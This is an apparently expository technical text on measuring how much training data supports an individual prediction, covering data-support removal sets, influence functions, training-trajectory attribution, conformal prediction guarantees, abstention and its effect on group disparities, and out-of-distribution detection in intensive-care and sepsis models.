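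All these test cases came from the same source as the training data, which hides a weakness of the score. In Young's two-region example, all the training data come from region A. If the model has a separate parameter for region B, no training record affects it, so resampling the records cannot change it. The resampling score in region B is then zero, the most reassuring value possible, although the prediction has no support. The Laplace approximation would give a high uncertainty there because the loss is flat in that parameter. Low variance under resampling is evidence of support only if some of the data bear on the prediction, so the score needs to be combined with a check on distance or curvature.

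### How many examples must go before the prediction flips

Another way to measure support is to find the smallest set of training examples whose removal changes the model's decision. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) call this set the data support of a prediction. For an image classifier, they count the decision as changed when networks retrained without the set misclassify the image on average.

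Trying every possible set is hopeless, so they trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For each test image, they recorded the networks' margin, which is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. They then fitted a linear model, called a datamodel, that predicts the margin from the list of training images included:

$$g(S)=\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i.$$

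The weight $\theta_i$ is the estimated contribution of training image $i$. To find the data support, the researchers removed the images with the largest weights, starting with ten and doubling the number each time, and retrained networks after each removal. They then estimated how many removals would bring the margin to zero and added 20% to that number to be safe.

Many predictions were fragile. For about half of 300 random test images, the estimated data support was at most 250 images, or half a percent of the training set. For a fifth of them it was fewer than 40. Retraining confirmed that removing the chosen sets was enough to flip the prediction for over 90% of the 300 images. The true sets may be smaller still, since the search doesn't guarantee the minimum. The choice of images to remove also matters a great deal. The best of the simpler methods for choosing them, including influence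 functions and distance in feature space, needed more than 600 removals per test image to flip a fifth of the predictions.

The drawback of this method is that it requires training many models. At the researchers' speed of 40,000 networks a day on a machine with eight graphics processors, training 300,000 takes about a week. That is feasible for small networks that each train in seconds, but not for a model that takes weeks to train once.

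Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, used influence functions to make the search cheaper. Their algorithm estimates how each deletion would change the predicted probability, sorts the training examples by this estimate, and adds up the largest effects until the total crosses the decision threshold. A refined version then updates the parameters, recalculates the effects and looks for a smaller set. They tested it on five text classification tasks with logistic regression, a model for which influence functions usually work well. The results for models that use simple word counts were:

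| Task | Predictions with a set found | Predictions flipped on retraining | Average size of set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Movie reviews | 78% | 78% | 151 |
| Student essays | 12% | 11% | 134 |
| Emotions | 91% | 91% | 345 |
| Hate speech | 67% | 60% | 415 |
| Tweets | 99% | 91% | 177 |

When the algorithm found a set, removing it usually had the predicted effect. The algorithm was less dependable when the inputs were numerical features from the language model BERT. With those features, it found a set for 90% of predictions on tweets, but only 68% flipped. A failed search doesn't prove that a prediction is robust, because the algorithm may have missed a set.

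One movie review in the test set praised a film for rising above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot", and the model wrongly classified it as negative. Deleting a single training review, which complained of a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy", would have reversed the decision. The two reviews shared a few words but little else. Yang and colleagues suggest that people could contest an automated decision by showing that the few training examples behind it are irrelevant or mislabelled. They also found that many confident predictions depended on small sets of training examples, so set size provides information that the predicted probability does not. But they did not test whether predictions that depend on small sets are more likely to be wrong.

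Set size is an imperfect measure of support because it also depends on how close the prediction is to the threshold. Suppose a clinic treats everyone whose risk is above 10%. Bringing Ruth's predicted risk of 12% below that threshold would require deleting 89 of the 480 deaths. If the threshold were 11.9%, deleting five would be enough, even though her prediction would still rest on 4,000 similar patients. A small set can therefore mean either that the prediction has little support or that it is close to the threshold. Unlike effective sample size, set size also describes the worst possible deletion, and an ordinary new sample of patients would hardly ever lack exactly those 89 deaths.

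Relabelling training examples usually flips a prediction with fewer changes than deleting them, because a wrong label adds evidence for the opposite answer. Ilyas and colleagues could flip half of the CIFAR-10 test predictions by mislabelling 35 chosen images for each. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) report that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples could always flip a prediction in the binary classifiers they studied. The number of examples they had to relabel was also closely related to the share of wrong labels in the training data. Relabelling is therefore a useful test of how much damage bad labels could do, but it does not measure the amount of relevant data.

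### Effects of groups that do not add up

The search by Yang and colleagues adds up the effects of single deletions, which can badly underestimate their joint effect when examples duplicate each other. Suppose the taxi company's data contain two identical 10 km rides at €30 instead of one. Deleting either lowers the predicted fare for 10 km by only €0.14, because the other keeps the fitted line almost unchanged, but deleting both lowers it by €9.85. An algorithm that ranks rides by their single effects could easily overlook the pair.

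*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether summing the influences of individual training examples predicts the effect of removing them as a group. Across many kinds of group in real data sets, the predicted effects correlated surprisingly well with the actual effects, though the predicted sizes could be far off. Summed influences are therefore accurate enough to rank groups, but not to calculate exactly when a prediction will flip. The paper's mathematical analysis also shows the correlation need not hold for other data.

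*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a correction for interactions between deleted examples. For linear models, the correction brought estimates closer to retraining results and could help select the most influential group. The refined search by Yang and colleagues addresses the same problem by recalculating the effects after a provisional deletion. On the essays, this reduced the average set from 352 examples to 134.

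### Why the estimates fail in deep networks

The derivation assumes a bowl-shaped loss with one minimum, but the loss of a deep network has many minima and flat directions. The Hessian is zero along a flat direction, so it has no inverse. Training also tends to stop before the loss reaches a minimum. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) measured how much each broken assumption contributes to the gap between influence estimates and retraining.

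Part of the gap between influence estimates and actual retraining arises because the derivation assumes the parameters move only slightly from their trained values, whereas retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum of the loss. Koh and Liang's encouraging neural network test avoided this difficulty by resuming training from the existing parameters after each deletion.

Damping causes another part of the gap between influence estimates and real retraining. Researchers add a small number $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, damping of 0.1 reduces the estimated movement by a factor of about 100. The estimate therefore applies to a network kept near its current parameters, a constraint that real retraining does not impose.

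Early stopping also matters, because if a network is still improving when training stops, further training changes its predictions even if no examples are removed. Bae and colleagues regard this change as a nuisance that influence functions should ignore. These three differences accounted for most of the gap in their experiments. The errors from linear approximation and from inverting the Hessian inexactly were much smaller, although the linear approximation error rose sharply when they removed more examples.

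They concluded that influence functions answer a different question well. The answer approximates the parameters that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D\big(f(x_i,\theta),f(x_i,\theta^s)\big)-\frac1n L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta^s$ are the trained network's parameters and $z$ is the example to delete. The term with $D$ penalises changes to the network's existing predictions on the training data. The middle term rewards a worse fit to $z$, and the last penalises any movement of the parameters. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function. In effect, it shows how a finished network would change if it had to forget one example while disturbing everything else as little as possible.

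For five kinds of network, they removed random images from a collection of handwritten digits and compared the estimates with both targets. The estimates' correlation with the results of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, while their correlation with the new target ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. They tested the removal of only 20 images per network, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the contrast is large. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the new target for language models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the new target as a response to the original method's poor performance in practice.

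The new target is useful for finding mislabelled examples, but less useful for measuring support. Telling whether a prediction depends on three records requires knowing what the network would have learned without them. A trained network may be able to forget a record with little change to its other predictions, even if training without that record would have led to the same answer.

Random variation between training runs makes even true leave-one-out effects hard to measure. Suppose a network's prediction has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across seeds, and deleting one record changes the average prediction by 0.02 points. With independent seeds, measuring that change with a standard error of 0.01 points would take 80,000 runs with the record and 80,000 without it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) write in *Under the Influence* that researchers increasingly doubt that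 leave-one-out effects are the right target, partly because of this sensitivity and partly because they tend to miss the effects of groups of records.

### Following the training run

A newer approach replaces the assumption of a perfect minimum with a record of the training run itself. A network learns in many small steps, each using a batch of examples. If example $z$ was in the batch at step $t$ of plain gradient descent, the estimated effect of leaving it out of that step is proportional to

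$$\eta_t\,\nabla f(x,\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_sH_s)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. On the right is the push that the example gave the parameters. The product in brackets describes how later steps shrank or redirected that push, and the factor on the left converts what remains into a change in the prediction.

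In a simple bowl with one parameter and constant curvature $h$, an equal push at every step of a long run has a total effect proportional to

$$\eta\big[1+(1-\eta h)+(1-\eta h)^2+\dots\big]=\frac1h,$$

which is the inverse Hessian again. If the curvature is zero, the classical formula divides by zero, but the sum over a run of $T$ steps is just $\eta T$. Following the run therefore needs no damping.

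*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the derivative through the whole training run exactly, working backwards from the final prediction to the first step. It also fixes the random seed and the order of the data, so the aim is to predict how this particular network would have behaved without an example, rather than how networks behave on average without it. This removes the variation between runs, so a good method can in principle predict the outcome perfectly.

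They tested the method by removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining, and comparing the actual losses with the predicted ones. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the method extrapolates linearly from the full data set. It also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, which standard procedures don't always do.

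Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) measured MAGIC's accuracy again in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation over ten seeds was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, it was above 0.99 in both cases. That test covered only the 2,048 examples used for fine-tuning, so the scores did not measure what the model had learned from its original training data.

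Computing time is the main obstacle. MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the model, and it must be rerun for every prediction. Chen and colleagues therefore run the backward calculation on mixtures of predictions and reconstruct the individual scores from the results. With 50 backward runs for 500 CIFAR-10 predictions, their best method for predicting the effect of removals had a correlation of 0.34, far below MAGIC's 0.91. With 100 runs it reached 0.45. This beat the alternatives that used the same amount of computation, but such scores would be a weak basis for a warning about one prediction.

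Methods that follow the training run with less computation often assume plain gradient descent, although most modern networks use AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) corrected this mismatch and compared the scores with the effect of leaving one example out of one training step. For the language model GPT-2, the correction raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate. For a small image network at a high learning rate, it raised the correlation from 0.015 to only 0.09. The remaining errors grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in the run, so these methods are least reliable for examples the network saw early.

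Scores that accurately predict the effect of deleting random training examples may still misidentify a removal set, the examples whose deletion would flip a prediction. A random 1% of CIFAR-10's training set contains 500 images, most of which have little to do with a given test image. A removal set concentrates on the images most important to the prediction, where duplicates and interactions matter more. Developers would therefore still need to retrain the network without the set to confirm that the prediction flips.

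A developer could also use MAGIC's scores in the sum of squares. For a single prediction, this would take as long as three to five training runs, compared with 200 for a typical bootstrap. But the developer can reuse the bootstrap models for every new patient, so the bootstrap would take less time in total after 40 to 70 predictions. The bootstrap might also be more accurate, since each bootstrap sample omits about 37% of the records, and MAGIC's straight-line predictions become less accurate well before that many are removed. Because MAGIC fixes the seed, its scores would leave out the variation between training runs unless the developer repeated the calculation with several seeds.

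## Turning a score into a warning: thresholds, false alarms and guarantees

A distance, a density or an effective sample size becomes a warning when someone chooses a threshold and flags every case beyond it, as Meyer and Pebesma did to mark a map's area of applicability. Setting the threshold to flag more cases catches more of the predictions that will fail, but it also raises more false alarms. The value of a flag also depends on how common failures are, which the threshold does not affect.

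### How many flags are right

Let $\pi$ be the share of predictions that fail. The share of flags that are right is then

$$\frac{\pi\times\text{sensitivity}}{\pi\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\pi)\times(1-\text{specificity})}.$$

Suppose a hospital makes 10,000 predictions, 1% of which fail, and its warning system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The system flags 90 of the 100 failures, but also 990 of the 9,900 sound predictions, so only about 8% of its 1,080 flags are correct. That share would be half if 10% of predictions failed, and under 1% if 0.1% failed.

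This is a good score by the standards of the field. If the scores of failures and of sound predictions follow bell curves of equal width, 90% sensitivity with 90% specificity implies an AUROC of about 0.96. AUROC doesn't depend on the failure rate, so most flags can be false even when it is high. With the same score, a stricter threshold that flags only 1% of sound predictions would produce about 158 flags, 59 of them correct, but it would miss 41 of the 100 failures.

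Whether 8% is too low depends on how the burden of reviewing a flagged case compares with the harm from an error. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) describe a rule that assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong prediction and a smaller loss, $\alpha$, to a withheld one. Withholding is worthwhile when the chance of error is greater than $\alpha$. If a doctor's review counts as a twentieth of an error, reviewing all 1,080 flagged cases gives a loss of 54, and the ten missed failures bring the total to 64, compared with 100 for no warnings. If a review counts as a tenth of an error, the total is 118 and the hospital would do better without the system. Both totals assume that the doctor always corrects the error.

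### Ranking a new case among held-out cases

To measure sensitivity, developers need a collection of failures, and failures may be rare or of a kind nobody has seen yet. The rate of false flags is easier to control because it requires only ordinary cases. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed in the 1990s, does this by ranking. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the version that detects unusual inputs:

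1. Choose a strangeness score, such as the distance to the ten nearest training cases.
2. Calculate it for $n$ held-out cases that played no part in training the model or designing the score.
3. Calculate the new case's score $s$ and count the held-out cases that are at least as strange. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

4. Flag the case if $p$ is at or below a chosen level, such as 0.05.

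Suppose two of 99 held-out patients are at least as strange as the new one. The p-value is (1 + 2)/100 = 0.03, so the program flags the new patient. If seven had been at least as strange, the p-value would be 0.08 and the program would not flag the new patient.

The guarantee requires the new patient and the held-out patients to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally probable. The new patient is then equally likely to have any rank, so the chance of being among the five strangest is 5%. This is true for any model and any score. But the guarantee can fail if the hospital starts admitting older patients or buys a different scanner, because the held-out patients no longer represent the new ones.

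The guarantee limits false flags among ordinary cases but sets no minimum share of thin-support cases that the system must catch. A program that gave each patient a random strangeness score would satisfy the guarantee while flagging 5% of ordinary patients and 5% of everyone else. A p-value of 0.03 also doesn't mean that the patient has a 3% chance of being ordinary. If 1% of 10,000 patients come from a foreign source and the program flags 90% of them, it also flags about 495 (5%) of the other 9,900, so only about 15% of the flags are right.

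"Ordinary" here means drawn from the same population as the held-out cases, which includes rare patients such as Nadia. A flag on her therefore counts as a false alarm under the guarantee, even though her prediction has almost no support. The program may still flag 5% of the population, and with a good score those flags would go to patients like her. The sepsis model COMPOSER uses a conformal test to withhold predictions for unfamiliar patients.

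The 5% is also an average over all the held-out sets a hospital might have drawn. With 99 held-out cases, the true rate for a particular hospital follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. About one hospital in eleven would have a rate above 8% without knowing it. With 999 held-out cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. Bates and colleagues also offer a correction that increases the p-values so that the limit holds for a chosen share of held-out sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 held-out cases, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

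For a large batch of cases, a hospital can instead limit the expected share of flags that fall on ordinary cases. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th smallest is at most $r\alpha/m$, and flags the $r$ cases with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that this keeps the expected share at or below $\alpha$, again on average over held-out sets, even though all the p-values depend on the same held-out cases.

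The procedure needs plenty of held-out data. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients are foreign and the hospital will accept 10% of its flags being false. With 99 held-out patients, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and the procedure flags nobody unless 1,000 patients have that p-value. Even with a perfect score, only about 200 would (the 100 foreign patients and 1% of the others). With 999 held-out patients, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. The procedure then needs only 100 patients with that p-value, and about 110 would have it with a perfect score.

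### Average coverage and coverage for one kind of case

Conformal prediction more often puts a range around a prediction. In the simplest version, a program calculates the model's errors on the held-out cases and sorts them by size. Suppose a model predicts how long patients stay in hospital, and the 95th smallest of 99 errors is four days. If the model predicts ten days for a new patient, the range is six to fourteen days. The new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so at least 95% of such ranges contain the true length of stay, however bad the model is. The share of ranges that contain the true value is called coverage.

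This 95% is an average over patients. If coverage is 97% for most patients and 57% for a group that makes up one in twenty, the overall figure is still 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 57% = 95%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose ranges are right 95% of the time overall but never for patients under 25.

Methods that keep ranges short on average can make this worse for rare cases. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) gives an example in which an input $x$ and an outcome $y$ are independent and each follow a standard bell curve. The smallest region that contains 90% of the pairs is a circle with a radius of about 2.15. If a program uses the vertical slices of this circle as its ranges, coverage is 97% at $x=0$ and 56% at $x=2$. Beyond the edge of the circle, the range is empty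 and coverage is zero. Since $x$ has no effect on $y$, the best range is the same everywhere, but the program shortens the ranges at rare values of $x$ because misses there barely lower overall coverage.

Coverage can also be uneven on ordinary data. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, tested a spam filter with a target error rate of 5%. Over eight runs, the error rate averaged 5.75% overall, but 3.64% for genuine email and 9.06% for spam.

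### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every point

Ideally, a 95% range would have 95% coverage for each exact combination of characteristics $x$:

$$P\big(Y\in C(x)\mid X=x\big)\ge 0.95.$$

Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, proved that no method can usefully guarantee 95% coverage at each individual input $x$ without assumptions about the data. For the guarantee to hold for every possible distribution, the predicted range must have infinite expected length at every $x$ that has zero probability on its own, such as an exact value of a continuous measurement. In classification, the set of possible answers must include each label at least 95% of the time, whatever the patient's characteristics, which makes the set nearly useless.

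The proof compares two worlds that differ only in the outcomes inside a region around $x$ so small that it contains one person in a million. In the second world, those outcomes are enormous. A sample of 10,000 people has a 99% chance of including nobody from the region, so the training data almost always look the same in both worlds, and the method returns the same range. To have 95% coverage in the second world, the range must include the enormous outcomes. These could be any size, so no finite range is long enough.

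The theorem doesn't apply to characteristics that recur exactly. If $x$ is just a few yes-or-no answers, a program can collect the people who gave the same answers and calculate a range from them alone. It still needs enough of those people, so the problem of thin support remains.

Assumptions can also restore the guarantee. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, derive the impossibility from classical testing theory, but they also point out that the textbook interval for linear regression has exact coverage at every $x$ if the outcomes really do follow a straight line with bell-shaped noise of constant size. In terms of effective sample size, that interval is

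$$\hat y(x)\pm t\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{N_*}},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the estimated size of the noise and $t$ is a constant set by the coverage level. For the 90 km taxi ride, with an effective sample size of 13, the interval is only about 4% wider than for an average ride, so its width gives no hint that a special tariff for long journeys could make it miss every fare.

### What guarantees for groups recover

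A natural compromise is to require 95% coverage only for groups that make up at least a chosen share of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to raise overall coverage. If the ranges miss only 0.5% of all patients, they miss at most 5% of any group that makes up a tenth of the population, even if every miss falls in that group. For a group of one in 100, overall coverage would have to be 99.95%, which requires at least 1,999 held-out cases for a finite range. With bell-shaped errors, the range would be about 78% longer than an ordinary 95% range. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better than this when the guarantee must hold for every possible group of the chosen size.

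Naming the groups in advance makes the problem much easier. A program can then rank each new case only among held-out cases in its own group. When Vovk calibrated the spam filter separately for each label, the error rates became 5.10% for email and 5.15% for spam. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues calculate a range for each sufficiently large group a patient belongs to and use the widest. This works if the collection of groups is simple compared with the amount of data. In a simulation with four overlapping groups, *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) found that two newer methods had accurate coverage in all four.

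Small groups remain a problem because a finite 95% range requires at least 19 held-out cases in the group. With exactly 19, the range's length depends entirely on the largest error. Vovk advises against categories with fewer than about 100 cases. With three held-out patients like Nadia, the only range with a 95% guarantee for her group is infinitely long. That clearly warns that the prediction rests on little relevant data, but it doesn't help her doctor. Grouping her with all pregnant patients would give a finite range, but the guarantee would then be for pregnant patients on average.

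Developers can also test how far a method falls short of case-by-case coverage. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes measures for this and uses them to compare several methods on real data. Such tests need outcomes from similar cases, so they are least informative about the rarest patients.

### Withholding predictions

A system can respond to a flag by withholding its prediction and passing the case to a person. Researchers call this abstention or selective classification. It usually improves average accuracy on the cases the model still answers, but *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found that it can also widen accuracy gaps between groups.

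They trained classifiers on five collections of photographs, X-rays and text, and withheld the predictions with the lowest confidence. Average accuracy rose in all five. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In a hair colour task, accuracy for the worst group fell as the classifier answered fewer cases.

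In one of the collections, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to rely on the tube and miss the fluid in patients without one. A detector would be most useful for these patients, because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

The explanation lies in how confidence is distributed among right and wrong answers. Suppose each answer is assigned the model's confidence as a number, positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Suppose also that these numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for the majority and on −0.5 for a minority. If the model answers every question, it is right for 84% of the majority and 31% of the minority. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 1, accuracy rises to 96% for the majority but falls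 to 18% for the minority, because most of the minority's confident answers are wrong. Jones and colleagues proved that for a broad class of symmetric distributions, abstention raises accuracy for groups that start above 50% and lowers it for groups that start below.

Training the classifiers to minimise the loss of the worst-off group largely fixed the problem. Accuracy for that group then improved steadily as the classifiers withheld more predictions, although small gaps remained on two of the collections. The method requires developers to know the groups during training.

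Abstention can also leave some groups with answers less often than others. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, studied three models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions. They measured confidence by the gap between the two highest class scores and set a single threshold meant to answer 80% of cases. On photographs of land birds and water birds, some pasted onto the wrong background, the share answered in the worst-served group was 13 to 22 points below the overall share. Using the highest class score alone reduced this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points but raised overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second collection, the same change raised error in the worst group by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and for one of the models it did no better than adding random noise to the original score.

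These experiments used confidence, which can be high even where training support is low. A warning based on training support would, by design, withhold more predictions from rare groups. That could protect them from confident errors like those in the X-ray example, but they would then depend more on whatever is used in place of the withheld predictions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can amplify disparities where uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) adds that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it would rather not serve.

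Withholding uncertain predictions doesn't always widen gaps between groups. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, built a system that distinguishes two types of lung cancer and withholds its answer when the conformal set contains both. The system reduced differences between racial groups and between the sexes in how often the set contained both types. With 95% target coverage, it withheld diagnoses for about 15 patients, and the number of misclassified patients fell from 14 to fewer than 4, though part of that drop came from a better classifier.

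The lung cancer study also shows that a conformal guarantee is easy to misread. A prediction set that contains both cancer types can't be wrong, so withheld diagnoses count as successes, and the errors are concentrated among the patients who get a definite answer. In one group of patients, a version of the system with 99% target coverage got 1.9% of its definite answers wrong.

Developers can also design the abstention rule to account for fairness. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) examined a model that predicts whether people have high incomes. When the rule used only uncertainty, the share of high earners whom the model missed differed by as much as 40 percentage points between demographic groups. A rule that also rejected predictions at high risk of unfairness reduced the largest difference to 20 points. But *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026)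 points out that researchers typically check the fairness of abstention only for broad groups. A system could pass such a check because it treats women and men equally well, yet still fail pregnant women with a rare clotting disorder.

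## Whether the warnings work in medicine

Researchers test medical warnings in two main ways. Some measure how well a score detects unusual patients by leaving a group, such as newborns, out of the training data and checking whether the score can tell that group from everyone else. Others collect outputs that doctors have judged wrong and check whether the score flags them. Hospitals mostly need the second kind of evidence, but the first is more common because it doesn't require anyone to find errors. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) adds that researchers usually evaluate a score on familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately, although a system in use receives both together.

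Tests with unusual inputs can also be too easy. In *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026), a detector caught all 50 foreign images, which were photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures, and wrongly flagged only one of 50 brain scans. According to the paper, CT scans of the brain and damaged MRI images would be harder to detect. A hospital is also more likely to submit one of those by mistake.

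### Withheld groups of intensive-care patients

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, ran a more realistic test on health records. They trained models to predict from the first 48 hours of data whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The records came from MIMIC-III (21,139 stays at a Boston hospital) and eICU (38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States). The models included a logistic regression, single neural networks and several kinds of ensemble. All but one had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85 for predicting death.

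The researchers first corrupted the test data by multiplying one variable by a factor of 10 to 10,000. Larger factors should have made the corrupted records easier to detect, but for most of the networks they made detection worse. The AUROC fell well below 0.5, which means the networks were more certain about the corrupted records than about the real ones. A network that has learned to associate a fast heart rate with death may extend that trend without limit, and so predict death with near certainty when the recorded heart rate is impossibly high. Combining several networks helps little if they all extend the trend in the same direction.

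Ulmer and colleagues then withheld groups of patients from training, based on sex, ethnicity, type of admission or a diagnosis such as epilepsy or kidney failure. In MIMIC-III, every method failed to detect these groups, except for newborns, whose measurements differed most from other patients', though two methods that model the data directly did less badly. One of the two was an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar patient.

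This test measured how well unusual patients were detected, and the models may still have been right about many of the patients who went undetected. But the failure mattered for emergency admissions. When Ulmer and colleagues withheld these patients from training, the models predicted their deaths with an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.74, and the uncertainty scores were barely better than guessing at recognising them, so the scores would have given no useful warning of the poor predictions.

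By contrast, models trained on one collection predicted deaths about as well in the other, even though the two collections hardly overlapped. A detector that perfectly identified patients from the other collection would have rejected all these predictions without making the remaining ones much more accurate.

### Near and far in later tests

Density models did better in a study at an intensive-care unit in Amsterdam. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021), Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues trained six of them on data from patients on their last day in the unit. The best was a flow, the same type of generative model as Glow. It had an AUROC above 0.9 for detecting patients with confirmed or suspected covid-19, and up to 0.98 for patients on drugs that support the heart and blood pressure. It also detected patients who were still four or five days from discharge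 almost perfectly. Many of these patients were much sicker than someone about to leave intensive care, which makes them easier to detect than people with epilepsy among other patients.

In the same study, Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that a density model can wrongly flag patients with a rare outcome as coming from a different population. If few patients in the training data died, those who are about to die may look unfamiliar to the model. A system that withheld predictions for them would miss the patients it was meant to identify. The researchers therefore advise developers to check the density scores of patients with the rarer outcome separately.

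Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, compared 7 density models and 17 scores calculated from trained classifiers. They used 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston collection. In the "far" tests, the foreign patients came from the other collection. In the "near" tests, they came from the same collection but differed in one characteristic, such as being 70 or younger when all the training patients were older. The table gives the AUROC of four of the methods for detecting foreign patients:

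| Training data and foreign group | Autoencoder | Flow | Mahalanobis distance | Highest class probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| eICU, other collection (far) | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.512 |
| eICU, other ethnic groups (near) | 0.551 | 0.611 | 0.584 | 0.471 |
| eICU, younger patients (near) | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.463 |
| MIMIC-IV, other collection (far) | 0.998 | 0.874 | 0.997 | 0.134 |
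| MIMIC-IV, other first care unit (near) | 0.794 | 0.318 | 0.740 | 0.660 |
| MIMIC-IV, younger patients (near) | 0.568 | 0.516 | 0.554 | 0.524 |

Density models and feature distances nearly solved the far tests. Part of this success may come from differences in how hospitals keep records, since the variables included how often staff took each measurement. Scores from these methods could still help a hospital decide whether to adopt a model built elsewhere. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* uses autoencoders this way, training one for each hospital to compare patient populations.

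In the near tests, most methods did about as well as guessing, though the autoencoder did fairly well in the test based on patients' first care unit. The flow was perfect in one far test but had an AUROC of 0.318 in the care-unit test, so good results in Amsterdam or on eICU don't show that it would work at another hospital. A hospital doesn't need a detector for differences in age. If a model's developers trained it only on patients over 70, a simple rule can withhold its predictions for younger patients.

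The highest class probability, which is the classifier's own confidence, was the least dependable of the four. In one far test its AUROC was 0.134, so the network was usually more confident about foreign patients than familiar ones. With a transformer, the AUROC in that test rose to 0.661. Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated the corruption test and again found that confidence scores from ordinary networks got worse as the corruption grew, while those from transformers generally improved. None of these tests measured whether the predictions for the detected patients were wrong.

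### COMPOSER and the "indeterminate" label

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, but hospital systems that predict sepsis tend to produce many false alarms. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, built a model called COMPOSER that can withhold its prediction. Each hour, it estimates from 40 variables whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next 4 to 48 hours. It works in three stages:

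1. The model reduces the weight of old measurements and compresses the record into a short list of features.
2. It compares these features with two sets of reference cases, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each set, it calculates a conformal p-value. Here a case is strange if its features point in a different direction from those of the other cases in the set.
3. If both p-values are 0.05 or lower, the model labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no prediction. Otherwise, a neural network calculates the risk of sepsis.

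A patient therefore has to resemble only one of the two sets to get a prediction. With a single set made up mostly of patients without sepsis, the model might reject the patients with sepsis it is meant to detect. Zadorozhny and colleagues raise the same problem for density models, but doubt that separate models for each outcome would be practical, because the outcome is unknown when the prediction is made. COMPOSER avoids this difficulty by checking each patient against both sets.

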